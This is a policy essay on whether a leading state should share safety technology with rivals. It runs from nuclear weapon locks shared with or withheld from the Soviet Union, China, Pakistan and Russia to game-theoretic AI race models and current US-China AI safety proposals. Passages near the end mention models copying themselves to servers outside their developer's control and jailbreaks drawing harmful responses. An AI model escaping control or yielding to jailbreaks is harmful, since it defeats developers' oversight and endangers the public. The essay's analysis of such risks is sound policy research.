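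Many government scientists wanted to share the locks anyway. They could argue that Pakistan already had the bomb and that a lock would not help it make another. Opponents could reply that the treaty's phrase "in any way" is broad, and that a lock does give a government more control over its weapons. American law was stricter still. According to Khan, it exempted such technology only for the nuclear powers that the treaty recognised.

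One proposal would have avoided most of these problems. After Pakistan's military coup in 1999, a friend of Lewis's argued in a newspaper article that the United States should declassify basic information about PALs. Pakistani engineers could then have built their own locks without using American parts they might distrust or showing anyone their designs. Washington had taken much the same approach with Moscow in 1962. Pakistan would have learned the principle of the lock but little about the later work on tamper-proofing, which was the part most useful against a capable thief.

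### Negative guidance, from France to Russia

The United States had already found a way to help another country without giving it designs. In the early 1970s the Nixon administration wanted to assist the French nuclear programme, but American law restricted sharing weapon secrets. So French scientists described what they planned to do, and American scientists told them whether they were on the right track, a method known as negative guidance. The arrangement stayed secret until 1989, when the Princeton political scientist Richard Ullman described it.

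Negative guidance lets the helper keep its drawings secret, and the recipient ends up with something it built itself and can trust. But the recipient has to reveal its plans, which is easier for an ally than for a rival. The method also doesn't separate safety from capability. Being told "no" can save a weapons programme years of work on a design that would have failed, and the French talks covered the weapons themselves as well as their safety.

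In the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023), Rady Ilkaev, of the Russian weapons institute VNIIEF, recalls that the Chernobyl disaster convinced most of his colleagues that rules and procedures were not enough. They wanted help with equipment that left less room for human error, and they knew the Americans were ahead in it.

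The work began in 1992, when Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, started to develop a container to protect the cores of dismantled Soviet warheads from crashes and fires. The engineers had to ask how large the Russian cores were and how much heat they gave off. Both subjects were delicate, but the Russians could answer without describing a whole warhead. Ilkaev's team visited Sandia that December to go over the specifications and the early fire and impact tests. In side conversations, the Russians suggested talking about dismantling warheads too.

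Paul White of Los Alamos took this suggestion to Washington but got no answer. The laboratories then started on a small scale on their own. Sandia took $1 million from its weapons budget to pay for an office and initial projects, and the State Department allowed joint seminars. David Nokes, who led the effort, remembers a bureaucracy "geared to preventing collaboration with the Russians", though nobody in it was willing to say no.

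In July 1993 six Americans met about thirty Russian specialists in Ekaterinburg, who greeted them with a shout of "Colleagues!" The two groups planned workshops on risk assessment and safe transport, and thought a shared glossary would be useful. By the end of September they had 40 projects under way, worth $500,000 in total, and the Americans had dealt with several hundred Russian specialists. The governments followed in 1994 with a formal agreement, the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange.

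A later project, known by its Russian acronym TOBOS, developed a system to monitor warhead containers. According to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, American engineers helped the Russians work out how to build their own system but did not hand over their code. This took longer than delivering a finished product because the Americans had to pass on their experience in conversation. It also meant that the Russians did not have to worry about a hidden back door, as Pakistan had with American locks, because their own engineers had written the software. Some of this work is publicly recorded only as a catalogue entry. Sandia lists *Safety and security technologies for Russian warheads* and *Russian technologies to provide security and monitoring of NW containers during transportation*, a 2005 conference paper from VNIIA, a Russian weapons institute.

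Some knowledge useful for weapons passed between the laboratories. Lev Ryabev, a senior Russian nuclear official, says that joint work on computing, modelling and explosive-driven generators gave Russia no practical solutions for its warheads, but deepened its scientists' grasp of the underlying physics and helped those who looked after the stockpile. American officials could accept this more easily with Russia, which already had thousands of warheads and decades of test results, than with a country still developing its designs.

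The cooperation soured as it grew. Roger Hagengruber, the Sandia vice president who had found the first $1 million, blames naive government involvement, wasted money, and companies and former officials who tried to profit from the Russians. Russia's security service became less willing to let foreigners in. Ding's case study ends in 2007.

### Ding's explanation: complexity and trust

To explain why the United States shared safeguards with some rivals and withheld them from others, Ding used archives and 20 interviews to compare four cases: the Soviet Union (1961–1963), China (1990–1999), Pakistan (1998–2003) and Russia (1994–2007). He argues that the balance of motives favoured sharing in all four, and that the technology therefore explains why the United States refused China and Pakistan.

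A country can share a simple safeguard, such as the early PAL, by describing the idea, but a complex one also depends on tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully write down and have to learn by working together. An experienced engineer may know things that drawings leave out, such as which sensor gives false alarms on a rough road or how long to keep testing a part that has already passed.

Hecker reports that China's weapons academy regards the loss of tacit knowledge between generations as its greatest long-term vulnerability, now that it no longer conducts nuclear tests. The academy runs a graduate school inside its security fence partly for that reason.

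Complex safeguards are also built into the weapon, so engineers can't discuss them for long without coming close to its design. Each side then has to trust the other to stop at the agreed limits and not use the talks to spy, and that trust takes years to build. Ding concludes that complex safeguards, unlike simple ones, can be shared only between scientists who already trust each other.

The people who did the work in Russia describe it similarly. Kassianova and Hecker (2023), in *The Human Dimension*, call the personal relationships between the laboratories integral to their success, and Ilkaev remembers suspicion fading gradually. RAND draws a similar lesson from the history of PALs. The participants may overstate the role of trust, since they have reason to value their own friendships and people who enjoyed a successful project tend to remember the trust more clearly than the funding.

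| Case | Safeguard | Earlier contact between weapons scientists | Recipient's arsenal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Early PAL, simple | Slight | Large | Shared the idea |
| China, 1990–1999 | Modern PAL, complex | Growing, then cut back | Small | Refused |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Modern PAL, complex | Slight | Small and new | Refused |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Container monitoring and other warhead safety | Close from 1992 | Very large | Shared through joint work |

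### Other ways to explain the pattern

The law explains the refusal to Pakistan fairly well, but it explains the refusal to China poorly, because the NPT bans such assistance only to countries it does not recognise as nuclear powers, and it recognises China as one. China had not joined the treaty when Agnew brought its request to Washington, but it joined in 1992, and according to Khan, American law then allowed for an exception. In dealing with France, American officials had treated the law as a reason to choose their words carefully. The law seems to have been decisive mainly where officials already had other reasons to refuse.

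Domestic politics is a more serious rival explanation, and it fits China best. In 1994 the same three American laboratories were pursuing exchanges with both Russia and China, with the support of the same under secretary of energy. Chinese weapons scientists were eager, and their candour impressed the Americans who visited them. Then Washington confined the Chinese programme to less sensitive subjects, and the contacts that might have produced trust dwindled. On this evidence, the lack of trust between scientists, which Ding's argument treats as a cause of the decision to withhold help, was partly a result of it.

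Ding can fairly reply that the 1999 scandal cannot explain either refusal, because the Department of Energy turned down the Chinese request in the 1980s and the Clinton administration decided against sharing PALs years before the Cox committee existed. Officials were also hostile to the Russian programme at first, and it survived because scientists on both sides kept it going. But those scientists needed permission and money, and they got much less of both for China.

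The collapse of the Soviet Union largely explains why Washington allowed and funded the work, and it made the Russians readier to accept help. Congress had passed a law to help secure Soviet weapons, and Russian laboratories were struggling to pay their staff. Sandia spent at least 80 percent of its funds for the work inside Russia. Hecker went to China half expecting similar turmoil and did not find it. The collapse does not explain what American officials told the Soviet Union in the 1960s, when that country was strong, but by Ding's own account that case did not need close cooperation.

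This casts doubt on the claim that motives favoured sharing in all four cases. They clearly did with Russia, where American officials feared that a failing state would lose track of its warheads. The danger was less urgent with China, and the fear of espionage was greater. Pakistan posed an urgent danger, but Khan points out that locks might have increased it by encouraging deployment. Ding may be right that sharing would have served American interests on balance in every case. But officials weighed the risks differently for each country, and could have refused China and Pakistan even if the technology had been simple.

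All four decisions also match the size of the recipient's arsenal. The United States shared with two countries that had large, well-tested arsenals and refused two that did not. By 1996 China had carried out 45 or 46 nuclear tests, against 715 by the Soviet Union and more than a thousand by the United States. Hecker writes that Americans worked with Russians as peers, while China "would clearly have more to learn". A detail of warhead design that Russia already knew might have saved a Chinese team several years. Officials who considered only the risk of leaking capabilities, and not trust, could have made the same four decisions.

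The safeguards also differed. China and Pakistan would have received locks, which go inside the weapon, whereas the best-known successes with Russia were containers and container monitoring. Engineers can discuss a container while revealing little about what it holds. Russia might also have been refused a modern PAL if it had asked for one.

Four cases are too few to separate all these causes. Ding's theory is most convincing about what a transfer requires once two governments want it, because engineers in the Russian case spent years on matters that no manual could have covered. It explains less well why Washington refuses a transfer.

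### The contacts that carry safety also carry secrets

Ding draws a dilemma from his theory. Complex safeguards can spread only through close and lasting contact between scientists, but that contact can also leak secrets. A government that restricts contact to protect its secrets also gives up its means of making a rival's weapons safer.

Hecker's account of China supports this, somewhat against his own argument. He rejects the common American belief that China built its arsenal mainly by theft, but he writes that Chinese visitors wanted to learn how American laboratories worked more than they wanted any particular design, since designs go out of date. Scientists who returned from American universities and laboratories brought home stricter experimental habits and the practice of checking computer codes against experiments. China then rebuilt its weapons academy along American lines. Security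 officers could do little about this learning because much of it took place in ordinary unclassified research. Complex safeguards require the same kind of knowledge.

The Americans learned a good deal in return. Agnew took home rock samples so that Los Alamos could study how the ground at Lop Nur transmitted the shock of a test. The later visits gave the United States its best information about the Chinese weapons complex, a source it lost in 1999.

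China's weapons institutes had also been working with Russia's since 1992, and a Chinese letter from 2020 described the cooperation as continuing. In Russian sources, Hecker found records of a great deal of joint science relevant to nuclear weapons, but little mention of the safety and security work that the Americans had wanted to do.

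## Whether a safer rival takes more risks

American officials worried twice that locks on nuclear weapons might encourage their owner to take more risks. They feared first that the Soviet Union would put its missiles on full alert, and later that Pakistan would move its weapons out of storage. Both worries are about risk compensation, the idea that people with better protection may take more risks, which offsets some or all of the protection. Economists have argued about this for fifty years, mostly in the context of car safety.

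### Peltzman's drivers

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman published *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, a study of the safety equipment that the American government began requiring in new cars in the 1960s, including seat belts, padded dashboards and energy-absorbing steering columns. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without this equipment. Peltzman used data from before the rules to project how many people would have died without them, and found that the actual number of deaths was about the same.

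Peltzman reasoned that drivers want to arrive quickly as well as safely. When a crash is less likely to kill them, driving fast is less dangerous for them, so they do it more. He also found some evidence of more accidents and more pedestrian deaths, which fits this explanation because seat belts don't protect pedestrians.

Later studies mostly found a smaller effect. *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behavior* (Robert Crandall and John Graham, 1984) found signs of riskier driving but a much larger benefit from the equipment. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, 2003) found that belts reduced deaths overall. It found no significant rise in deaths among people outside the car, which more careless driving should have caused. Drivers therefore seem to offset at most part of the safety benefit.

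Rival states may offset more of a safety gain by taking extra risks than drivers do, because drivers face speed limits and police and are not usually racing each other. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds models of AI competition, accepts that seat belts and bicycle helmets keep most of their safety benefit, but argues that AI developers will take extra risks to outdo each other.

### Hazard times activity

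For a rival, the general form is simple:

total risk = hazard per unit of activity × amount of activity

Total risk is roughly the number of units of activity multiplied by the hazard of each unit, as long as the risks are small. A unit might be a month with missiles on alert or one deployment of an autonomous weapon. Suppose a recipient carries out one unit a year at a hazard of 2 percent, and a shared method halves the hazard to 1 percent. If its activity rises by half, total risk falls to 1.5 percent a year. If its activity rises to two and a half times the old level, total risk rises to 2.5 percent, and everyone would have been safer without the method.

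The break-even point here is a doubling of activity. In general, sharing lowers total risk as long as activity grows by a smaller factor than the hazard shrinks. Increased activity can therefore cancel out a small improvement much more easily than a large one. A method that removes 10 percent of the hazard stops helping once activity rises by about 11 percent, while one that removes 90 percent helps until activity has grown tenfold.

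The total risk also depends on how the leader responds. Suppose the leader already uses the method and runs a 1 percent risk, while the recipient runs a 2 percent risk, for a total of 3 percent. After sharing, the recipient's risk per unit of activity halves and its activity rises by half, so its risk falls to 1.5 percent. If the leader responds by raising its own activity by half, its risk rises to 1.5 percent and the total returns to 3 percent.

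A driver who speeds at least gets home earlier, which an economist would count as a benefit. But the leader gets no such benefit when its rival fields more weapons, so it could reasonably refuse to share a safety method even if sharing would reduce total risk somewhat.

### Helping a new nuclear state

The formula takes the recipient's response as given. Formal models try to derive it from what each side wants. One of the earlier models, in Feaver and Niou's *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (1996), concerned nuclear assistance. It starts from the premise that denying countries critical materials, as non-proliferation policy does, makes those that build a bomb anyway more likely to build an unsafe arsenal. In the model, the United States can keep condemning such a country, attack it, or give up on the non-proliferation goal and help make its weapons safer.

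In their models, the right choice depends partly on whether the United States is a purist or a pragmatist about proliferation. It also depends on the other country's size, affinity with the United States and tolerance for risk, and on how far its programme has advanced, from not yet having a weapon to full deployment.

Risk compensation depends partly on how advanced the rival's programme is. If a country without nuclear weapons expects safety help after building them, it has more reason to build an arsenal. Once it has fully deployed its weapons, help can no longer have that effect. China's AI industry is well past the corresponding point, so American help could hardly tempt China to enter the race, but it could still affect what China deploys and how soon.

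### When every team builds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The probability that the project succeeds equals the winner's level of safety. If it fails, there is a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

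Teams mind losing more in some races than in others, and the model's term for how much they mind is enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that a team with an enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's victory as 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the result is short:

winner's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

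The second team can always win by cutting its own safety far enough below the leader's to make up the gap. It holds back only if the resulting AI would be so dangerous that the team would rather lose. A larger lead requires a deeper cut and lets the leader be more cautious. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a 20 percent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.3 gives 40 percent. A capability leak that narrows the lead would therefore itself make disaster more likely.

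In this model, reducing the burden of safety always helps, provided every team gets the method. With two teams, maximum enmity and no team knowing any team's capabilities, a method that cuts that burden by a third can lower the chance of disaster from 50 to 25 percent. Someone always builds the AI in the model, so the method cannot cause anyone to build it who would otherwise have held back.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a given level of safety slows every team equally, which leaves out the case of a leader deciding whether to share a better safety method. Extending their formula to that case shows that sharing the method can make the winner less safe than withholding it. With an enmity of 0.6, a lead of 0.05 and a method that halves the slowdown, the winner's safety is about 8 percent if neither team has the method, 50 percent if only the leader has it, and 17 percent if the leader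 shares it. Safety falls when the leader shares because the second team can then go faster at any given level of safety, so the leader has to take more risks to stay ahead.

This calculation makes sharing look worse than it would be in the real world. It counts only the winner's safety, and the second team never wins when capabilities are public, so it includes no benefit from making that team's systems safer. In reality, both countries deploy AI, and an accident in either can hurt the other. But the example shows that a method that makes safety easier to achieve has some value in a race, even if it contains no capability secrets.

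Armstrong and colleagues also found that disaster is least likely when no team knows anyone's capabilities, including its own. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2022) qualifies this finding. Rivals who learn about each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and race harder. Technical talks about safety are one way they can learn this.

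### When a state can wait

States can also hold a technology back until they understand it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this option. Two rivals learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a rival can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to make, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both sides. Both would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster.

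Here a safety improvement can raise the overall risk of disaster. In one example, with low enmity and one side behind, both rivals always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard waits. Above about 20 percent, the leader waits too, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy only the weaker version. A shared method that cut the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 percent would therefore lead both states to stop waiting and deploy their most powerful version. The race as a whole would become more likely to end in disaster, though a much larger cut would make it safer.

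The danger that a better safety method will lead a state to take more risks is smaller between bitter enemies, because they are already willing to deploy their most powerful systems and so have less caution to lose. Mild rivals are more restrained to begin with, so a method has to be more effective before it benefits them.

Stafford and colleagues apply this to weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Major powers have held back from fielding them for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial fix might persuade governments that the weapons are safe enough while considerable risk remains. Stafford and colleagues advise that researchers may sometimes do better to wait until a method reduces the danger substantially before sharing it, or to work on making a less powerful system safe so that states choose it instead. Gan (2026) reports in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed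 of Frontier AI* that Fudenberg and Koh reached a related result for two competing firms, in which perpetual racing can be sustained when risk is low but not when it is high.

Trager and four co-authors studied the same trade-off with a simpler model, which Modeling Cooperation turned into an interactive web tool. Developers choose among systems, and the better-performing ones are less safe. A breakthrough makes every system safer, and developers respond by picking a more powerful one. This can cancel the whole safety benefit. It can also raise total risk, but only if the breakthrough works equally well at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers that combination highly unlikely in practice.

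Making safety easier to achieve reliably lowers risk in this model when developers have already reached their performance limit. They have nothing more powerful to switch to, so they keep the extra safety. Careless developers are the most likely to be at that limit, so a small improvement in safety methods reduces risk the most when they receive it. Somewhat careful developers may need a large improvement before their risk falls.

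### The race experiment

Most of this literature is theoretical. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behaved when they played such a race. The researchers recruited participants online, paired them and told each to run a company competing with the other's to develop a technology. Their analysis covers 338 people.

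In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe opponent. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

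Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60 percent as when it was 90 percent, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The first result bears directly on risk compensation, because it suggests that players kept the benefit of the lower risk instead of offsetting it by playing Unsafe more often. Players did choose Unsafe more often in a version added later with a maximum risk of 10 percent, although the direct effect was not statistically significant after the first round.

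The result in the title came from a search through the data afterwards. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so a player who was behind was more likely to take the risk. The effect was barely significant in one of the two full statistical models (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). It disappeared, or slightly reversed, for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves.

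The opponent's behaviour was a better predictor. When a player was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had played Unsafe (p = 0.002 or less in both models). The word "Drives" in the paper's title is too strong even for this result, which the paper acknowledges is an association, because each choice depends on everything that both players did earlier.

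### Keeping the recipient behind

A leader that shares safety methods but withholds capabilities deliberately keeps its rival behind. If falling behind makes a rival reckless, withholding capabilities works against the purpose of sharing safety methods. The experiment provides a little evidence for this concern, and Stafford and colleagues give the conditions under which it would be justified.

In their model, a laggard waits if it is far behind or does not much mind losing. The race is then safer with a clear leader than with a tie. If enmity is high and the laggard's weaker technology still has a fair chance of winning, the laggard gambles, and the race would be safer if it caught up. China is only months behind, so it looks much more like a laggard with a fair chance than one that is far behind, but nobody has a good way to measure the enmity.

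Withholding capabilities can also make it safer to share safety methods. A Chinese developer short of advanced chips may already be building the most powerful system it can, so it could not easily respond to a new safety method by building a stronger one. In the trade-off model, this is the situation in which making safety easier to achieve lowers risk. This argument fails if the method makes better use of scarce chips. Modeling Cooperation notes that its model leaves out safety work that raises the limit on performance, and expects some risk compensation from such work.

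Together, these models support sharing with a frustrated and capable laggard more than one might think. Such a state is already deploying its most powerful systems, so making them safer reduces the danger to everyone. Sharing is harder to justify when the recipient is still holding some systems back, because a modest safety improvement may then be worse than none.

For that recipient, the leader could ask for restraint in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The pact needs no outside enforcer, but when the rewards of being first are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two sides falls within a middle range. Such a deal limits activity as well as hazard, and Gan's model of three racing AI companies suggests that limiting activity could matter a lot.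 The model assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Making every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the chance to about 54 percent, while a common limit on the speed of research lowers it to about 4 percent.

Gan also finds that the companies would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its capability discoveries immediately, because none could then get ahead. This is close to the opposite of withholding capabilities, though Gan warns that real publication is slow and partial and that foreign rivals read it too. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) find that subsidies to safety-conscious developers reliably improve safety only if those developers are much more careful than their competitors.

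### From players to governments

A government cannot learn from any of this how much more activity to expect from a particular rival, which it must know to apply the break-even condition. The modellers chose the values for enmity and hazard to show what is possible. Stafford and colleagues also assume that when several outcomes are stable, the rivals settle on the least dangerous one.

The models treat a state as a single player that weighs disaster against defeat, but in the Soviet Union separate organisations kept the warheads and fired the missiles, and rival designers fought over strategy. A safety method might reach a ministry that had never been the most cautious, or give cautious officials an argument they lacked. The experiment resembles a government even less. Its players each faced a stranger online for about nine rounds, had no allies or voters, and could lose only their own winnings,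 whereas a real AI disaster would also hurt people who took no part in the race.

Evidence from real states is scarce. Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, tested a related idea, that countries fight more conventional wars when they feel safe from nuclear war. Using new data on nuclear capabilities, they found that several measures of nuclear stability were associated with a substantially higher probability of conventional conflict. This suggests that governments respond to safety by taking other risks, but the study concerns the balance between arsenals, which is very different from one state giving another a device or technique.

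A direct test would have to compare a recipient's behavior before and after it adopted a shared method, and separate the method's effect from the effects of other changes. That would be hard to do. In the Soviet Union, for example, new missiles raised readiness within a few years of the American disclosures.

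## Current proposals for what to share with China

Since 2024, analysts have published several proposals, some written with Chinese colleagues, for which methods to share with China to make its AI safer without making it more powerful. Nearly all of these analysts would share something, but they disagree about what. The most cautious would mainly discuss rules and procedures. Others would explain a technique in general terms but withhold the details, and one would compare how much a method adds to safety with how much it adds to capability.

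### Rules and procedures

Karson Elmgren, who wrote the RAND commentary of January 2025, thinks it is safer to avoid technical subjects. American and Chinese experts could instead compare the risk management frameworks that organisations in both countries have published. They could also discuss red lines, the points at which a model's abilities or behaviour should cause alarm, and "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises particular precautions if its models gain particular abilities.

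Elmgren expected the United States to learn from some of this. All three Chinese AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing how to do it. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a proposal for the two governments to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026).

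China has also gained a body for Americans to talk to, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Elmgren had noted that China lacked one. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how the association emerged.

Talks of this kind reveal little sensitive information, but participants also learn little from them. A Chinese developer who hears that American companies test for biological misuse before releasing a model still has to work out how to run the test. Elmgren admits that such talks could still lead to risk compensation, because an organisation that manages risk better may feel able to put AI to riskier uses. One of Elmgren's fears is that China's armed forces will adopt slightly safer but still unreliable systems, and that one of these will set off a crisis.

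### Four risks in four areas

In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues published a framework for assessing technical cooperation area by area. It considers four risks: joint work might advance the world's most capable AI, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give a hostile partner a way to do harm.

They assess these risks in four areas. Verification mechanisms are technical ways for one party to check another's claims about its AI systems or computers. Protocols are written procedures and good practice. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research, and evaluation covers methods for testing models.

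| Area | Advances the frontier | Advances the rival | Exposes secrets | Opens a way to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluation | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

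Protocols are the best candidates for sharing because they record what both sides already know. The danger is mostly political, since states and companies have long used technical standards to favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues cite Chinese actors who promoted standards in an international body and then used a trade rule to impose them on foreign companies in China, but they regard such cases as exceptions.

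Verification methods are nearly as suitable for sharing. A check on how much computing power a developer used to train a model can confirm or refute the developer's claim without revealing anything else about the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. But an inspector in a data centre might learn about its security, and a partner who helped design the check might build in a way to cheat. Developing the check in public, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, would make cheating harder.

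Infrastructure is riskier to share because it has many uses. A partner could tamper with a shared computing cluster or use it to develop something dangerous, though sharing also makes such misuse easier to notice. Sharing some testing software, such as the British government's Inspect, probably gives away no secrets.

Sharing evaluation methods can reveal ways to improve capabilities, because testers use elicitation techniques to draw out the most a model can do. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A test for a dangerous ability also lets anyone who wants that ability measure their progress toward it. Tests for biological or nuclear dangers may require secret knowledge, unlike tests for false or biased content.

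Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are better suited to cooperation between rivals than the other two areas they rated, but they do not advise against cooperating on those two. The 22 authors based their ratings on judgement rather than measurement and did not try to estimate the benefits of cooperation. No rating exceeds "moderate", and the four areas do not include alignment methods such as RLHF.

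The low rating for protocols also depends on both sides already knowing what they write down, which isn't the case when a leader tells its rival something new. The framework is therefore more reassuring about joint work between equals than about the one-way sharing that the PAL precedent suggests.

### Technical subjects with few side effects

Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, looked for technical subjects that a leader could discuss more freely. They wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, about Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts of rival states. They recommend three areas of research with low capability externalities:

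- **Multi-agent safety** keeps AI systems from causing harm when they interact, as trading programs did in the "flash crash" of 2010. It works on the interactions and leaves each system's own abilities alone.
- **Power aversion** keeps a system from seeking money or influence that its task doesn't call for. If anything, it makes the system less capable.
- **Anomaly detection** spots unusual behaviour that may mean something has gone wrong. It can even slow a system down with false alarms.

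They also divide tests for dangerous abilities into two groups. Tests of offensive abilities, such as helping to build a biological weapon, should stay secret, because testers often make the model better at the task to measure it. Tests of evasive abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself to a server outside its developer's control, are safer to share, because a rival would struggle to use a model that escapes all human control against a particular target.

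Guest and Williams warn that sharing research on even these subjects can advance capabilities. Research on whether models can copy themselves may help developers build AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. This matters more now than in 2024 because agents have become a major product. Multi-agent safety research has become riskier to share for the same reason, since a technique that stops agents from interfering with each other could also let a developer run larger teams of them. A list of subjects considered safe to share can therefore go out of date within a couple of years.

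Talks can also reveal how capable the leader's models are. If a company mentions that it has started testing for a certain danger, it hints that its models may soon pose that danger. The recipient may define misuse differently from the sender. Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", so a filter designed to block weapons advice could also help to censor political speech.

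### How to run a test, but not what is in it

Christina Knight and Scott Singer would share more technical detail. Their *Foreign Affairs* essay, *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), starts from a large gap in protection between Chinese and American models. According to American government research that they cite, DeepSeek's R1-0528, a Chinese model, accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Standard jailbreaks, tricks for getting round a model's safety controls, drew harmful responses from DeepSeek's models 94 percent of the time, against 8 percent for comparable American ones.

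Knight and Singer propose sharing how to run safety tests while keeping the tests' content secret. One such test puts researchers of varying skill in a secure laboratory and measures whether AI advice helps them make dangerous compounds. The two countries could discuss how to secure the laboratory and which harmless experiments can stand in for dangerous ones. They would not disclose how testers get the most help out of the model, or the biological and chemical knowledge involved.

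Current proposals would let experts discuss safeguards that work from outside a model, such as filters and usage restrictions. They would exclude methods that need access to the model's inner workings, because discussing those might reveal how the developer built it.

Both lines are clear in principle but hard to apply. Advice on how to run a test, such as telling the model to "think step by step", can also improve the model's performance. Knight and Singer propose that the two countries discuss using AI models instead of human experts as testers, but a developer could also use that technique in training.

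A bigger problem with the line around safeguards is that most leading Chinese models are open, so anyone can download the weights and run the model without the developer's filters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, identifies careful filtering of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from an open model. But developers filter the data while building the model, which seems to put the method among those Knight and Singer would withhold. The safeguards they would share work best for models that stay on a company's own servers.

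*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes sharing more than Knight and Singer do. It accepts their choice of topics but adds alignment methods and techniques for keeping models within safe environments. It also proposes joint work on the security of open models, which it calls an unsolved technical problem. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy) suggests that the countries compare the best ways to test whether models would help with biological and chemical weapons, though Knight and Singer would keep much of that detail secret.

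*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which also cites the PAL case, makes the broadest argument for sharing alignment methods. It argues that no state wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligent system, so every state has a reason to share solutions to alignment. This argument is persuasive for a method that reliably controls such a system, but less so for today's methods, which work imperfectly and may also make a model more useful.

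Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) would decide when to cooperate based on the harm rather than the method. In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025), he points out that a faulty self-driving car in Shenzhen hurts people in Shenzhen, whereas a model that helps design a pathogen endangers everyone. He would cooperate only on dangers that cross borders, and according to ITIF, that cooperation would include joint research and testing. Leaders can use this distinction to judge when a safer rival is worth having, but they would still need to work out which methods would leak capability, and the dangers that cross borders often involve the most sensitive knowledge.

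### 25 percent safer, 2 percent more capable

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), accepts that some capability will leak and asks whether the gain in safety is worth it. Sheehan argues, for example, that Americans would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. If direct technical exchange proved too risky, the two sides could discuss their broader approaches to testing instead.

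The example looks less favorable if the recipient responds to the added safety by using its models more. If each use of a Chinese model becomes a quarter less hazardous, total risk returns to its old level once the method has caused use to grow by a third (0.75 × 1.33 ≈ 1). Growth that would have happened anyway doesn't count against the method. But the method is likely to cause some extra growth. Doubts about reliability and security are holding back the adoption of AI agents, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. A method that eased those doubts would bring agents into more workplaces.

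The 2 percent gain in capability is also large relative to the American lead, which Bloomberg Intelligence put at 6 percent in June 2026. If both figures measured the same thing, one such method would close about a third of the gap, and three would close nearly all of it. The leader would gain no capability, since it already has the methods. Sharing all three might still be wise, because together they would cut the hazard of each use by about 58 percent if their effects multiplied. But a leader that approved each method separately could give away most of its lead without intending to.

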